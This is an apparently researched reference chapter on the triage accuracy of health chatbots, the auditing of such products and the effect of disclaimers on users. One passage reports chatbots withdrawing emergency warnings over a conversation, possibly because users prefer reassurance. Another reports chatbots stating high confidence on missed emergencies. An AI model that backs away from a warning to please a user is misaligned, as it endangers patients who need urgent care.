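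OpenAI objected to the test as a whole. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios" because health conversations in ChatGPT don't usually unfold that way. OpenAI also told CNBC, according to eWeek's *Would ChatGPT Health Recognize Your Medical Emergency?*, that the tool is meant for ongoing conversations in which users can ask follow-up questions and add context. The objection has some force, because the prompt ruled out clarifying questions, and when the six models wrote freely, 37% of their replies asked the patient at least one.

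But a longer conversation can also make the advice worse. *SIM-UT* (2026) describes tests of three health chatbots, in South Africa, Kenya and India, using simulated users who replied over several turns. The chatbots identified emergencies but withdrew the warning later in the conversation. A test with one message and one answer can't detect this, and withdrawing the warning might raise user satisfaction scores, since people like to hear that they needn't go to hospital. OpenAI holds the conversations that could show which effect is stronger in ChatGPT.

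### The trade-off behind the advice

Any system that sorts patients needs a threshold for how likely an emergency must be before it sends someone to hospital. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) examined this threshold separately from medical knowledge. They asked each model how likely it was that the patient in a vignette needed emergency care, asked for a recommendation in a separate query, and worked out what threshold would explain the recommendations.

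The threshold for recommending emergency care depends on how bad each kind of error is. If a missed emergency causes harm *M* and an unnecessary hospital visit causes harm *U*, expected harm is lowest when the system recommends emergency care whenever the probability of an emergency exceeds *U* / (*U* + *M*). This threshold is 1/11, or about 9%, if a missed emergency is ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit, and 10/11, or about 91%, if an unnecessary visit is ten times as bad.

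On the Mount Sinai vignettes, ChatGPT Health caught 48% of emergencies and sent about 10% of non-emergencies to hospital. Newer or larger models, including GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5, caught 94% to 100% and sent 12% to 28%. These models and GPT-5-mini, the small model reportedly behind ChatGPT Health, ranked the cases well, giving a random emergency a higher probability of being one than a random non-emergency 95% to 99% of the time. When Yamin and colleagues told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as serious as an unnecessary visit, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, with no more unnecessary referrals.

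This suggests that a sentence of instructions from the developer could prevent many misses, which is more than a warning to the user can do. But the threshold explains only part of the problem, because even at the same false-alarm rate, ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities implied. The main result for newer models also depends on the same four emergency vignettes, so it shares their weaknesses. Two of the four researchers work at Microsoft, which sells a competing health chatbot, and a third did the work as an intern there.

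False alarms are a problem too. If one health question in a thousand were an emergency, a 12% false-alarm rate would send about 120 people to hospital for every emergency caught. The real number would be lower, because most everyday health questions are much milder than these vignettes, but a developer would have to test ordinary questions to know how much lower.

### Errors in psychiatric cases

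In psychiatry, chatbots are strongly biased towards rating cases as urgent. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots on 112 vignettes, divided equally among four levels of urgency. An LLM wrote the vignettes and a psychiatrist screened them. The chatbots received each vignette as a single message, typically over 500 words, that contained every relevant fact.

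The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%, confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%), each time advising an assessment within 24 to 48 hours. The other 763 of their 786 errors (97.1%) overestimated the urgency, so they never under-triaged a case below the emergency level. They did worst on cases that needed an assessment within a week, getting only 19.6% right, and four chatbots got none right. ChatGPT Health had done best on cases in the middle of the urgency range.

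Clinicians find the middle cases difficult too. Fifty of them rated the vignettes, and two clinicians rating the same vignette agreed 63% of the time, compared with 58% for a chatbot and a clinician. The chatbots missed 8.1% of emergencies when judged against the clinicians' consensus instead of the label chosen in advance.

The missed emergencies often lacked the usual alarming signs. The chatbots' explanations mentioned that the person had severely deteriorated or could no longer protect themselves, but justified a slower response by citing the absence of active suicidal intent or violence.

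The main test also required the chatbots to state their confidence. Their stated confidence was "high" in 95.6% of all responses, including all 23 missed emergencies. A company therefore couldn't use stated confidence to decide when to show a stronger warning, at least with these models. Newer models may be different. *ELICITED* (2026), a test in which models ask questions before triaging a case from hospital records, found that GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 reported lower confidence when they badly under-triaged, while other models reported higher confidence.

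Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to be more over-cautious in other cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro was 25 percentage points more accurate overall than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it missed one emergency, while the older model missed none. One case is far too few to show that the newer model is less safe, but it shows why overall accuracy is a poor basis for choosing a model.

Two of the psychiatric researchers work for Microsoft and own stock in the company, and a third is a Microsoft contractor. The researchers tested the models through a programming interface, not through the consumer apps, which have their own instructions and safety features.

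### Consistent errors and harmful answers

The highest miss rate comes from Japan. Harada (2026), in *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on Japanese symptom descriptions, with ten possible actions from rest to calling an ambulance. In mild and intermediate cases, its answers stayed within a generous acceptable range. In cases with red flags, the main action it recommended was not urgent enough in 99.7% to 100% of responses. It most often recommended self-care for a sudden severe headache, for a swollen face or lips with throat discomfort, and for bleeding that wouldn't stop.

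This miss rate may not be typical of chatbots. The prompts told GPT-4o-mini to act as a layperson and avoid diagnosis and treatment advice, so its answers may partly simulate how an ordinary person would react. The red-flag results come from only six scenarios, and the study defined acceptable actions using a written policy based on Japanese triage research, without clinicians judging the cases.

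The audit's findings on repeated runs are more useful. Harada ran the model at two settings of temperature, which controls the randomness of its answers. At the low setting, agreement between runs on the red-flag cases rose from about 0.45 to over 0.9, but the advice was just as unsafe. Many replies said to act immediately while recommending self-care, so a scorer looking for urgent language would have passed them.

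Chatbots also make errors that have nothing to do with urgency. In a BMJ Open study, two experts rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI, DeepSeek and Grok to ten questions in each of five areas: cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. HealthDay (2026) reported that 49.6% of the answers were problematic and 19.6% were highly problematic. When asked about alternatives to chemotherapy, chatbots often said that these were unproven but still suggested acupuncture, herbal remedies or special diets, and some pointed to clinics offering them. Such an answer could lead someone to delay cancer treatment, but a triage test would never include the question.

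The 49.6% figure overstates how often ordinary questions get bad answers. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the researchers used an adversarial approach meant to strain the models, and the chatbots did better on closed questions. The lead author, Nicholas Tiller, defended the wording of the questions, arguing that people who already believe in raw milk will ask about it in those terms. That is a good reason to include leading questions in a test, but the result applies only to people who ask that way.

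### Which results are out of date

The researchers collected the BMJ Open answers in February 2025, and all five companies' chatbots have changed since. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini are also old models. Yamin and colleagues noted in July 2026 that the version of ChatGPT Health in the Mount Sinai test was no longer publicly accessible, less than seven months after the test. In June, OpenAI moved free users to GPT-5.5 Instant, which it describes as better at recognising when someone may need urgent care. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new health upgrade beats doctor-written answers, OpenAI says*, the rate of incorrect health statements fell by 71% in two months. OpenAI opened the health section to US users in July.

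The six models in the replication are also older than the current ones, as are the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models in the psychiatric test. By August, Weilnhammer and colleagues could no longer access Grok-3 or Grok-4 through the service they had used, so six trials are missing. Even GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, which researchers tested in the summer, now have successors.

Newer models probably triage better on average, but a particular newer model may not. Weilnhammer and colleagues compared older and newer versions in four model families and found changes in emergency detection of between −3.6 and +7.1 percentage points. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that handle patients' requests, found triage pass rates from 32% to 88%. Nearly all the agents, even the weak ones, reliably escalated obvious emergencies. But Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 94% of the safety checks and only 36%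 of the triage checks, while the smaller Gemini 3 Flash passed 60% of the triage checks. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and the Claude models often screened one patient thoroughly and acted too early with the next.

Physician-facing tools can also misjudge urgency. Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence Errs on the Safe Side in a Structured Test*, gave the Mount Sinai vignettes to OpenEvidence, which looks up medical sources before it answers. It under-triaged 12.5% of emergencies, and all the misses were in the symptom-only versions.

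### How to audit a product

Since published tests go out of date and rarely cover the exact product, a company has to run its own. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) recommends starting with cheap automated tests over many cases, then simulated conversations, then review by clinicians, because automated scoring misses some problems that clinicians catch. The steps below follow that order where possible.

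1. Test the product that users will get, including the developer's standing instructions, the warnings and any stored health records. Record the model version and the dates. Results from the bare model are only a first screen.

2. Write new cases and keep them private, so that they can't end up in training data. Include textbook emergencies and slow-building ones, psychiatric crises, messages written by a relative, and plenty of minor complaints, or over-triage will go unseen. Write each case both with and without test results, and have clinicians judge the two versions separately, since removing a result can change the right answer.

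3. Have at least five clinicians judge each case without seeing the chatbot's answer. Weilnhammer and colleagues treated a case as clear if 75% of the clinicians agreed and usually accepted two neighbouring levels if they didn't. They paid $65 for 12 ratings. At that price, six ratings each for 300 emergencies would cost about $10,000, which is little for a company launching a health product.

4. Run every case in several formats with the same facts: a message in a patient's words with a free answer, the same message with a forced choice, and a conversation in which the tester answers the chatbot's questions from a script. Fraile Navarro and colleagues call the scripted conversation the most important missing experiment in this research. Add versions in which a relative plays the symptoms down and in which the user pushes back against going to hospital.

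5. Score the first action the reader would take separately from the timing and from any "if this happens, go now" conditions. LLM judges can do most of the scoring, but clinicians should check a sample without seeing the judges' scores. The two judges in the replication disagreed on 11.5% of the free-text answers.

6. Repeat each run. A chatbot that misses a particular case one time in ten will still get it right five times out of five 59% of the time, so five runs are a minimum for emergencies. Count a case as failed if any run misses it.

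7. Calculate the confidence interval from the number of different emergencies, not the number of responses. GPT-5.4 missed none of 28 emergencies in the psychiatric test, but the 95% interval still runs up to 12%. The next table gives the number of different emergencies needed to be 95% confident that the miss rate is below a limit.

| Emergencies missed in the test | Needed for a 5% limit | Needed for a 1% limit |
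| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |
| 3 | 153 | 773 |

8. Set the acceptable balance between missed emergencies and unnecessary visits before looking at the results, and report both rates. Report how far off the misses were as well. *ELICITED* uses the share of cases that a model places at least *r* levels too low, for each value of *r*, and the ranking of models changes with *r*. Advising a stroke patient to rest at home is a much worse error than advising a same-day visit, though a simple miss rate counts them equally.

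9. Adjust the results for the mix of questions that real users ask, using conversation logs where privacy rules allow it. Repeat the emergency cases, with some new ones added, whenever the model or its instructions change.

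## Whether users see, believe and act on warnings

A warning prevents harm from wrong advice only if the chatbot shows it and the user notices it, understands it, believes it applies to the answer on the screen, and makes a better choice because of it.

Experiments on health warnings rarely measure what people actually do. Most measure how much people trust the chatbot, and some measure what they intend to do next, such as checking the answer elsewhere. Trust, intention and behaviour can each change without the others, so a fall in trust is only weak evidence that anyone would decide differently.

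### Whether the warning appears

Warnings inside chatbot answers have become rare. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 common patient questions, three times each, to 17 LLMs released between 2022 and 2025. They counted the answers that explicitly said the model was not a medical professional or could not give medical advice. The share fell from 26.3% for models released in 2022 to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

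The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the later ones are averages over very different products. Gemini 1.5 Flash, for instance, included a disclaimer in 57.2% of answers in 2024. But the rate also fell within OpenAI's models, from 26.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 16.5% for GPT-4 and zero for GPT-4.5. Across all the models, disclaimers were more common in answers about symptoms (14.1%) than in those about emergencies (4.8%) or medicines (2.5%).

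Sharma and colleagues could not tell why the companies' models changed. In a parallel test on medical images, more accurate models added fewer disclaimers (correlation −0.64), so developers may have come to think disclaimers unnecessary. In O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors*, Pat Pataranutaporn, who studies human-AI interaction at MIT, suggests that companies have a commercial reason to drop disclaimers, because doing so makes people worry less about false advice and use the product more.

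Researchers at the Charité hospital in Berlin appear to have found the opposite when they put 227 real patient questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3. Of the 908 answers, 97% told the patient to consult a professional, and all four models gave stronger warnings as the questions became more urgent (*Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, 2026).

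The two studies reached different results because they counted different things. Sharma and colleagues did not count a sentence as a disclaimer if it merely suggested seeing a doctor. The Charité team scored each answer by the highest step it reached on a five-step scale, which runs from no warning, through a general disclaimer, to advice to seek care urgently. An answer that said both "I am not a doctor" and "see your GP" was scored as a referral, so the scale cannot show how many answers contained a disclaimer. Both studies tested Grok 3. It gave no disclaimers in the first, while 89% of its answers in the second told the patient to see a professional, some of them urgently.

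Advice that becomes stronger with urgency is more useful than a fixed sentence, but much of the advice the Charité team counted had little to do with urgency. For the third of questions mild enough for online advice to be a sufficient first step, three of the four models still usually told the patient to see a professional. Patients who get this advice nearly every time learn little from it about their current symptom. GPT-4o also produced most of the ratings, and its agreement with two doctors ranged from moderate to substantial.

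Explicit disclaimers do not seem to be a good indicator of danger either. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* used ten fictional eye emergencies and found almost no correlation, for DeepSeek R1, between how often the answers to a case included a disclaimer and how often they were potentially harmful. In *Comparing AI Chatbots to Live Practitioners of Homeopathy*, researchers asked four chatbots for homeopathic remedies, and the warnings depended more on the chatbot and the date than on the complaint. Users therefore cannot assume that an answer without a warning is safe.

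The Charité team and Sharma and colleagues both queried the models through a programming interface, which returns answers without the consumer app's fixed footer. Their figures therefore cover only warnings inside the answers. People using ChatGPT or Gemini still see a line such as "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of the screen.

Search engines are a partial exception. Google's AI Overviews are AI-written summaries that appear above the search results, and the company has said that they tell people when to seek expert advice. Gregory's Guardian article *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* reported that no disclaimer appears when users first see medical advice there. According to the Irish Examiner's reprint, Google did not deny this, or that the disclaimers sit below the summary in smaller, lighter type. Pataranutaporn told the Guardian that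 disclaimers disrupt automatic trust and make people engage more critically, but the evidence on whether users believe and act on warnings is much more mixed.

### Whether users notice and understand it

Many readers miss even a visible warning. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*, showed 200 Chinese adults aged 60 or over screenshots of a chatbot answering one question about a travel or service decision and one about poor sleep. Half saw only the answers. The other half also saw source labels and a short panel with a warning that the answer might be incomplete and a recommendation to check authoritative sources or ask a professional.

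Afterwards, 75% of the second group said they had noticed a prompt about sources, but so did 15% of the first group, who had not been shown one. If 15% of the people in the second group who missed the prompt also said they had noticed it, then about 71% of that group really did notice it ((0.75 − 0.15) / (1 − 0.15) ≈ 0.71). These people were shown large, high-contrast text and had no symptoms to worry about, so a frightened person at night would probably notice less.

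In a less successful German experiment from October 2023, 508 adults read a chat in which a fictitious chatbot answered questions about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Some first read a notice that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and that its information might be of poor quality. Later, 55% of the participants answered incorrectly when asked whether anyone had told them about the data sources.

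Readers who notice a warning may still misunderstand it. Zhou and colleagues explored this in a preregistered experiment on using LLMs for health information, in which they randomly assigned 500 US adults to five groups. The 116 people in the baseline group saw only "AI can make mistakes" under the chat, as in commercial products. The other 384 first went through a set of cards. Each card named and explained a risk and showed an example of a bad reply to a health question, with an explanation of what was wrong. Readers had to wait five seconds on every card and rate how important it was. Some groups read about risks specific to health and others about LLM risks in general, and some also got cards on how LLMs work. All 500 people then read the same five scripted conversations, on subjects from diabetes to loneliness.

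Some readers learned something from the cards that they had not learned from the footer. One wrote that a few of the replies had seemed fine until the card pointed out the fault. Others misunderstood the cards, including a reader who thought a privacy example showed an AI retrieving a real person's medical records. Some understood the risk but decided that it applied to other people. One paid $20 a month for ChatGPT and so assumed that the bad examples came from a worse product.

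Readers do not reliably take cautious wording inside an answer as a warning. In *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026), 115 people, mostly in Germany, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, rated 15 chatbot answers about chest pain, rashes, headaches, heartburn and fever in a child. Some answers were confident in tone and others tentative ("It's probably just eye strain or dehydration"). The tentative answers averaged 4.98 out of 7 for sounding confident, and the confident ones averaged 4.87.

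### What warnings do to trust

Warnings change trust more dependably than other outcomes. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, average trust in LLMs for health information was 3.13 out of 5 in the baseline group and 2.73 among people who had read the cards, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.66). Cards about health risks lowered trust by a further 0.26 compared with cards about general risks. Cards on how LLMs work had a smaller effect (0.21), which was not statistically significant in the main test.

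The next table compares this result with three others. The figures for Yu and colleagues and for the sunscreen experiment were converted from the published statistics. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments on labels for AI-made images in social media posts, which don't involve medical advice but use a similar kind of warning.

| Experiment | What it compared | Change in trust or belief (standard deviations) |
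| --- | --- | --- |
| Zhou and colleagues | Risk cards against a standard footer | −0.45 |
| Yu and colleagues | Warning panel and source labels against neither | −0.29 |
| *Labeling AI-generated media online* | Labelled posts against unlabelled posts | −0.21 and −0.25 |
| German sunscreen experiment | One notice against none | −0.14 (not significant) |

The sunscreen notice is the closest of these to what a company would put on a screen, and it had the smallest effect. The experiment had a 92% chance of detecting an effect of 0.30, so a moderate effect is unlikely but a small one is possible. The effect was still not significant when people who had failed the recall question were left out. Trust was much more strongly related to people's general attitudes to chatbots than to the notice.

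The most demanding warning had the largest effect. But few people would read through a set of cards with a compulsory pause before asking about a rash, and a company that required it would lose users. Zhou and colleagues also compared the cards with the footer, so their experiment shows how much more effective the cards are, but not whether the footer has any effect.

Lower trust is an improvement only if people trusted the chatbot too much before. In the sunscreen experiment the information was correct, so a notice that worked would have made people doubt good advice. The case for lowering trust is stronger in Zhou and colleagues' study, where the people who knew least about LLMs trusted them most at the start. The cards narrowed that gap. By a rough calculation from the published coefficients, trust fell by about 0.7 points among people who got both knowledge questions wrong and by about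 0.1 among those who got both right. This result came from an exploratory analysis with at least ten such tests, so it could be due to chance (p = 0.033).

The cards did not make people surer about when to rely on an LLM. Average confidence was 3.97 out of 5 in the baseline group and 3.85 among those who saw the cards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Zhou and colleagues interpret this as a failure of the warning to support decisions. The result is weaker than it looks, because the study measured how sure people felt with a single question and did not measure whether they were right. The people who knew the least were also the most confident at the start, and some loss of confidence might have been good for them.

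The cards also shifted people's preferences for medical questions from LLMs towards ordinary search, by 0.29 standard deviations. It is unclear whether this makes anyone safer. Levine and Mehrotra found that searching the web did not change people's triage accuracy, which stayed at about 74%.

Some researchers suspect that disclaimers can increase trust in AI, because an admission of fallibility sounds honest. Todkar (2026) makes this argument in *The Transparency Trap*, based on a survey of 52 people, most of them highly educated, who rated short paragraphs with and without disclaimers. The evidence is a few written comments, including one saying that the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits. The AI paragraphs were about AI systems, so the survey did not test medical advice from a chatbot. The disclaimer's position had no significant effect on how much people said it influenced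 them.

Todkar's survey is much too weak to show that disclaimers raise trust, and the experiments in the table all point the other way. The survey does show that asking people how much a warning affected them is a poor way to measure its effect. People who saw no disclaimer rated a disclaimer's influence on them at 3.12 out of 5, while those who saw one gave ratings between 3.23 and 3.40.

### What people say they will do

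Warnings tend to change intentions less than trust, and not always consistently. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, the panel and source labels raised older adults' intention to check the answer from 4.41 to 4.72 out of 7, but their intention to follow the advice hardly changed (5.03 without the panel, 4.97 with it). The image labels lowered people's stated likelihood of sharing a post by 0.11 to 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 to 0.25 for belief.

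Zhou and colleagues found that many readers of the cards intended to verify important information but rarely said what they would verify or how. A person with a symptom probably has no good way to check a chatbot's answer that takes less effort than phoning a nurse.

Denecke and Gabarron asked whether people would seek a second opinion after reading each answer. Agreement ranged from 50% to 89% for the seven answers with a disclaimer and from 41% to about 88% for the eight without one. The ranges overlap almost entirely, which might suggest that disclaimers make no difference.

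But the design cannot support that conclusion or the opposite one. Six of the seven answers with a disclaimer were accurate, while four of the eight without one were wrong, and people had more reason to want a second opinion about the wrong ones. The researchers had an AI tool write the answers and judged their accuracy themselves, and everyone read them in the same order. The one wrong answer with a disclaimer told a person with recurring heartburn that the condition was never dangerous and could be ignored. After reading it, 89% wanted a second opinion, but only 11% thought the advice was accurate, so they probably wanted one because of the advice rather than the disclaimer.

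Their data are more informative about how people respond without a warning. Inaccurate advice lowered people's trust by about two points out of seven, so readers do catch many errors. But 27% thought the wrong answer about chest pain was accurate, and 36% thought the same of the wrong answer about a headache with disturbed vision. A warning can help most in cases like these, where the error looks plausible.

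Other evidence on seeking care is limited. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* describes research on disclaimers as inconclusive but cites one study in which people who heard a disclaimer were significantly more likely to contact a health professional.

### What people do

Yu and colleagues included one small measure of behaviour. People could tap an unobtrusive line below the survey questions to see more about the sources, and 42% of the warned group did so, compared with 27% of the others. After adjustment for differences between the groups, including a higher share of college graduates among the warned, the odds ratio was 1.76 (confidence interval 0.95 to 3.27). The warning may therefore have increased curiosity about sources, but tapping a line takes almost no effort, and the panel it opened held only brief, neutral text. None of the answers in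 the experiment contained an error, so it could not test whether the warning helped people catch one.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, came closer to measuring appropriate reliance. They gave 400 US adults two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and asked them to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographed jars. Participants answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again, with a bonus for correct answers. The researchers chose the advice so that it was wrong about as often as it was right. One group saw a sentence after every GPT-4o answer reminding them to verify the information. Another saw uncertain words highlighted, and a third saw advice with the final answer held back.

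The analysis uses only the cases where the person's first answer differed from the advice, because only then does the person have to choose. It produces three numbers:

- the share of helpful advice that people followed, *F*
- the share of unhelpful advice that they rejected, *R*
- the appropriate reliance ratio, *F* / (1 − *R*), which compares how often people followed helpful and unhelpful advice.

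A ratio of 1 means that people followed good and bad advice equally often. A warning that made people follow both less, in the same proportion, would leave the ratio unchanged.

| Task and condition | Followed helpful advice | Rejected unhelpful advice | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logic, no disclaimer | 66% | 44% | 1.17 |
| Logic, disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 1.62 |
| Estimation, no disclaimer | 80% | 39% | 1.32 |
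| Estimation, disclaimer | 74% | 47% | 1.38 |

For the estimation task, the table counts people as following the advice if they moved more than halfway towards it.

On the logic questions, the disclaimer reduced how often people followed wrong advice from 56% to 44%, without making them warier of good advice. The ratio improved significantly (p = 0.04), which neither of the other two interventions achieved. On the estimates, people with the disclaimer followed less of both kinds of advice, and the ratio barely changed.

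The logic result is encouraging but fragile. Bo and colleagues made 12 comparisons of this ratio, across three interventions and several definitions of following the advice, so it would not be surprising to get one result at p = 0.04 by chance. The disclaimer did not significantly raise the share of logic questions that people answered correctly in the end. Participants also had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, which can itself make people think harder. People who turn to a chatbot because they have no idea what a symptom means have no initial answer to commit to.

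*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews a trial by Kıyak and colleagues in which medical students worked on diagnoses with ChatGPT. Students who saw the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes were as ready to take its diagnostic advice as students who saw no warning. Medical students know more about medicine than the public, which could make them less dependent on a warning or better able to use one.

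The review covers experiments on product search, writing and medical decisions, and concludes that general warnings are among the easiest measures to deploy but have the weakest and most mixed effects. In one of these experiments, Spearing and colleagues found that a source-focused intervention made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular false claims. More specific information did better in a study by Cabrera and colleagues, where people caught more of an AI system's errors in three different kinds of task when they were told where it tends to fail.

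A general warning such as "AI can make mistakes" applies equally to every answer, so it gives readers no reason to doubt one answer more than another. At best, they trust good and bad advice alike slightly less. Bo and colleagues' logic result is the main evidence that a general warning can sometimes do better. The warning may have prompted people to reread an argument they were able to check, but few people can check medical advice by rereading it.

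Blanchard and colleagues also point out that all 18 studies in their table examine reliance, but only six examine whether people tried to verify an answer and only two examine whether they became sceptical of it. When a warning fails, researchers usually cannot tell whether people overlooked it, disbelieved it or had no means of acting on it, and each problem needs a different remedy.

### Habituation

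Nearly all these experiments showed people a warning once or a few times. Zhou and colleagues' participants saw their cards in one sitting, and Bo and colleagues' typical participant finished in under ten minutes. A regular ChatGPT user sees the same footer under recipes, emails and homework for months before asking about chest pain. People respond less to something the more often they see it (habituation), so the published effects are probably larger than those in a product people use daily.

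Research on software warnings supports this concern. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains while they looked at computer security warnings (*How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, 2015). Activity in the visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw the same warning and kept falling with further viewings. Warnings that changed in appearance held attention better.

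The best-known example involving medicines is the alert that hospital software shows when a doctor prescribes a risky drug or combination. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed the research and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts. Habituation explains only some of these overrides, since many alerts were irrelevant to the patient and the doctor was right to dismiss them. But people also learn to stop reading alerts when many are irrelevant. A disclaimer under every chatbot answer is irrelevant most of the time, and it does not interrupt the user as a drug alert does.

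People do not learn to ignore every warning. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) analysed more than 25 million warnings in the Chrome and Firefox browsers. Chrome users clicked past about 70% of the warnings about insecure connections but fewer than a quarter of those about malware and phishing sites. Malware and phishing warnings stop the user at a specific page and name the danger there, which a general footer disclaimer cannot do.

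Bo and colleagues expect the same of chatbots. They suggest that static disclaimers may work best for new users and short interactions, and that developers could vary the wording or show the warning only where errors are especially likely. Targeting warnings this way requires a system that can predict its own errors, but in Weilnhammer and colleagues' psychiatric test, the chatbots reported high confidence every time they missed an emergency.

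### How to test a warning before launch

A company that relies on a warning should test it like any other safety feature, both with people who have never seen it and with people who have seen it many times. The simplest useful design randomly assigns people to use the product with or without the warning. Comparing two warnings, as in the comparison of cards and footer, doesn't show whether either is better than no warning.

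Participants should be members of the public, including older people and people who know little about AI. Each should read a case as if it were their own or a close relative's. They first say what they would do, then read the chatbot's answer and decide again, as in Bo and colleagues' experiment. Another group can skip the first question, to check how much asking it changes people's behaviour.

The answers shown to participants should come from the company's own audit. They need to include real chatbot errors, especially missed emergencies, because a warning that helps people reject absurd advice may not help them catch a plausible mistake. They also need to include correct instructions to call an ambulance, to test whether the warning makes people ignore that advice. Since some participants will read dangerous advice, the researchers have to correct it at the end and direct them to reliable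 help.

Participants must also be free to do what the warning recommends. Bo and colleagues asked theirs not to consult outside sources, which kept outside information from affecting the measurements but also prevented participants from checking the answers. In a product test, people should be able to open a search page, reread the answer, ask the chatbot a follow-up question or choose to phone a nurse, and the software should record what they do, with their consent. Recording each stage separately shows whether a warning fails because people don't see it, don't believe it or don't act on it.

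| Stage | What to record |
| --- | --- |
| Noticed | Whether people can pick out the warning's wording from a list after the chat has closed, corrected for guessing by the unwarned group |
| Understood | What people think the warning asks them to do about this answer |
| Believed | How likely people think it is that the answer is wrong, compared between right and wrong answers |
| Acted on | Whether people look something up, ask someone or change their decision |
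| Acted on correctly | How often people follow right advice and reject wrong advice |

Whether a warning helps people tell good advice from bad matters more than how much it changes their average belief in the answers. If it makes people think every answer is 10 percentage points more likely to be wrong, they are more suspicious but no better at telling good advice from bad.

To measure habituation, some participants should use the chatbot for ordinary tasks for a few weeks, with the warning in place, before they are given the health cases. If the warning has a much smaller effect on this group than on new users, the company should use the smaller figure, since it is closer to what regular users will experience.

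The test also has to be large. The next table shows how many decisions about wrong advice each group needs for an 80% chance of detecting a given improvement at the usual 5% significance level. It assumes that people without the warning follow wrong advice half the time.

| Share following wrong advice, with the warning | Decisions needed per group |
| --- | --- |
| 40% | about 390 |
| 45% | about 1,560 |
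| 48% | about 9,800 |

Several decisions by one person give less information than the same number by different people, so having each participant make more decisions does not reduce the number of participants needed in proportion. The appropriate reliance ratio also excludes decisions where the person already agreed with the chatbot, which may be common with medical advice.

Showing that the warning does no harm is harder still. If 90% of people follow a correct instruction to call an ambulance, researchers need about 2,800 decisions per group to be reasonably sure that the warning has not reduced that share by more than two percentage points. A company whose product answers millions of health questions could collect that many, but most of the chatbot experiments described here had about 500 participants or fewer.

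Before seeing any results, the company should write down the smallest drop in wrong reliance that would justify counting on the warning and the largest loss of correct reliance it would accept. It should apply both limits to the people who know least about AI as well as to the whole group, because an average can hide differences between users. Zhou and colleagues found that the same cards affected people very differently depending on what they already knew.

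## How much harm a disclaimer can remove: a worked calculation

Suppose a company tests its warning and finds that users become 10% less likely to follow the chatbot's advice. The company still can't tell whether the warning prevents harm, because some of the advice that people stop following was right. A small model, created for this reference, shows the tradeoff between avoiding bad advice and losing good advice. Its round numbers are illustrative, though most are close to values researchers have measured.

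### The model

The model covers people who have a real emergency and ask a chatbot about it. It needs four quantities:

- *u* is the share of emergencies that the chatbot under-triages.
- *f* is the share of users who follow its advice.
- *d* is the relative cut in following that the disclaimer causes, so that *f*(1 − *d*) of users follow the advice when they see the warning.
- *s* is the chance that a user left to their own judgement seeks emergency care.

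Anyone who doesn't follow the chatbot uses their own judgement. Without a disclaimer, the share of people who reach emergency care is therefore (1 − *u*)*f* + (1 − *f*)*s*. The first term is the share who follow correct advice, and the second is the share who ignore the chatbot and go anyway.

The example uses *f* = 0.7. Lewis, Stone and colleagues (2021), in *Patient compliance with NHS 111 advice*, linked 3.6 million calls to England's NHS 111 phone line with hospital records and found that 68.6% of callers advised to go to the emergency department went within 48 hours. The example also uses *s* = 0.7, slightly above the 67.5% of emergencies that laypeople recognised in Schmieding and colleagues' vignette test. It uses *d* = 0.10, which is between the two reductions Bo and colleagues found in an estimation task, where people who saw a disclaimer followed 7.5% less of the helpful advice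 and 13% less of the unhelpful advice.

A weak chatbot has *u* = 0.5, close to the 52% in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. A better one has *u* = 0.1.

### Two chatbots with the same disclaimer

In 10,000 emergencies, the weak chatbot gives 5,000 people advice that isn't urgent enough, and 3,500 of them follow it. With the disclaimer, 350 of those people use their own judgement instead, and 245 of them seek emergency care. But the chatbot correctly tells the other 5,000 to go to hospital, and the disclaimer makes 350 of them stop following that advice too. Of these, 105 stay at home, so the disclaimer leads to a net gain of 140 people seeking emergency care.

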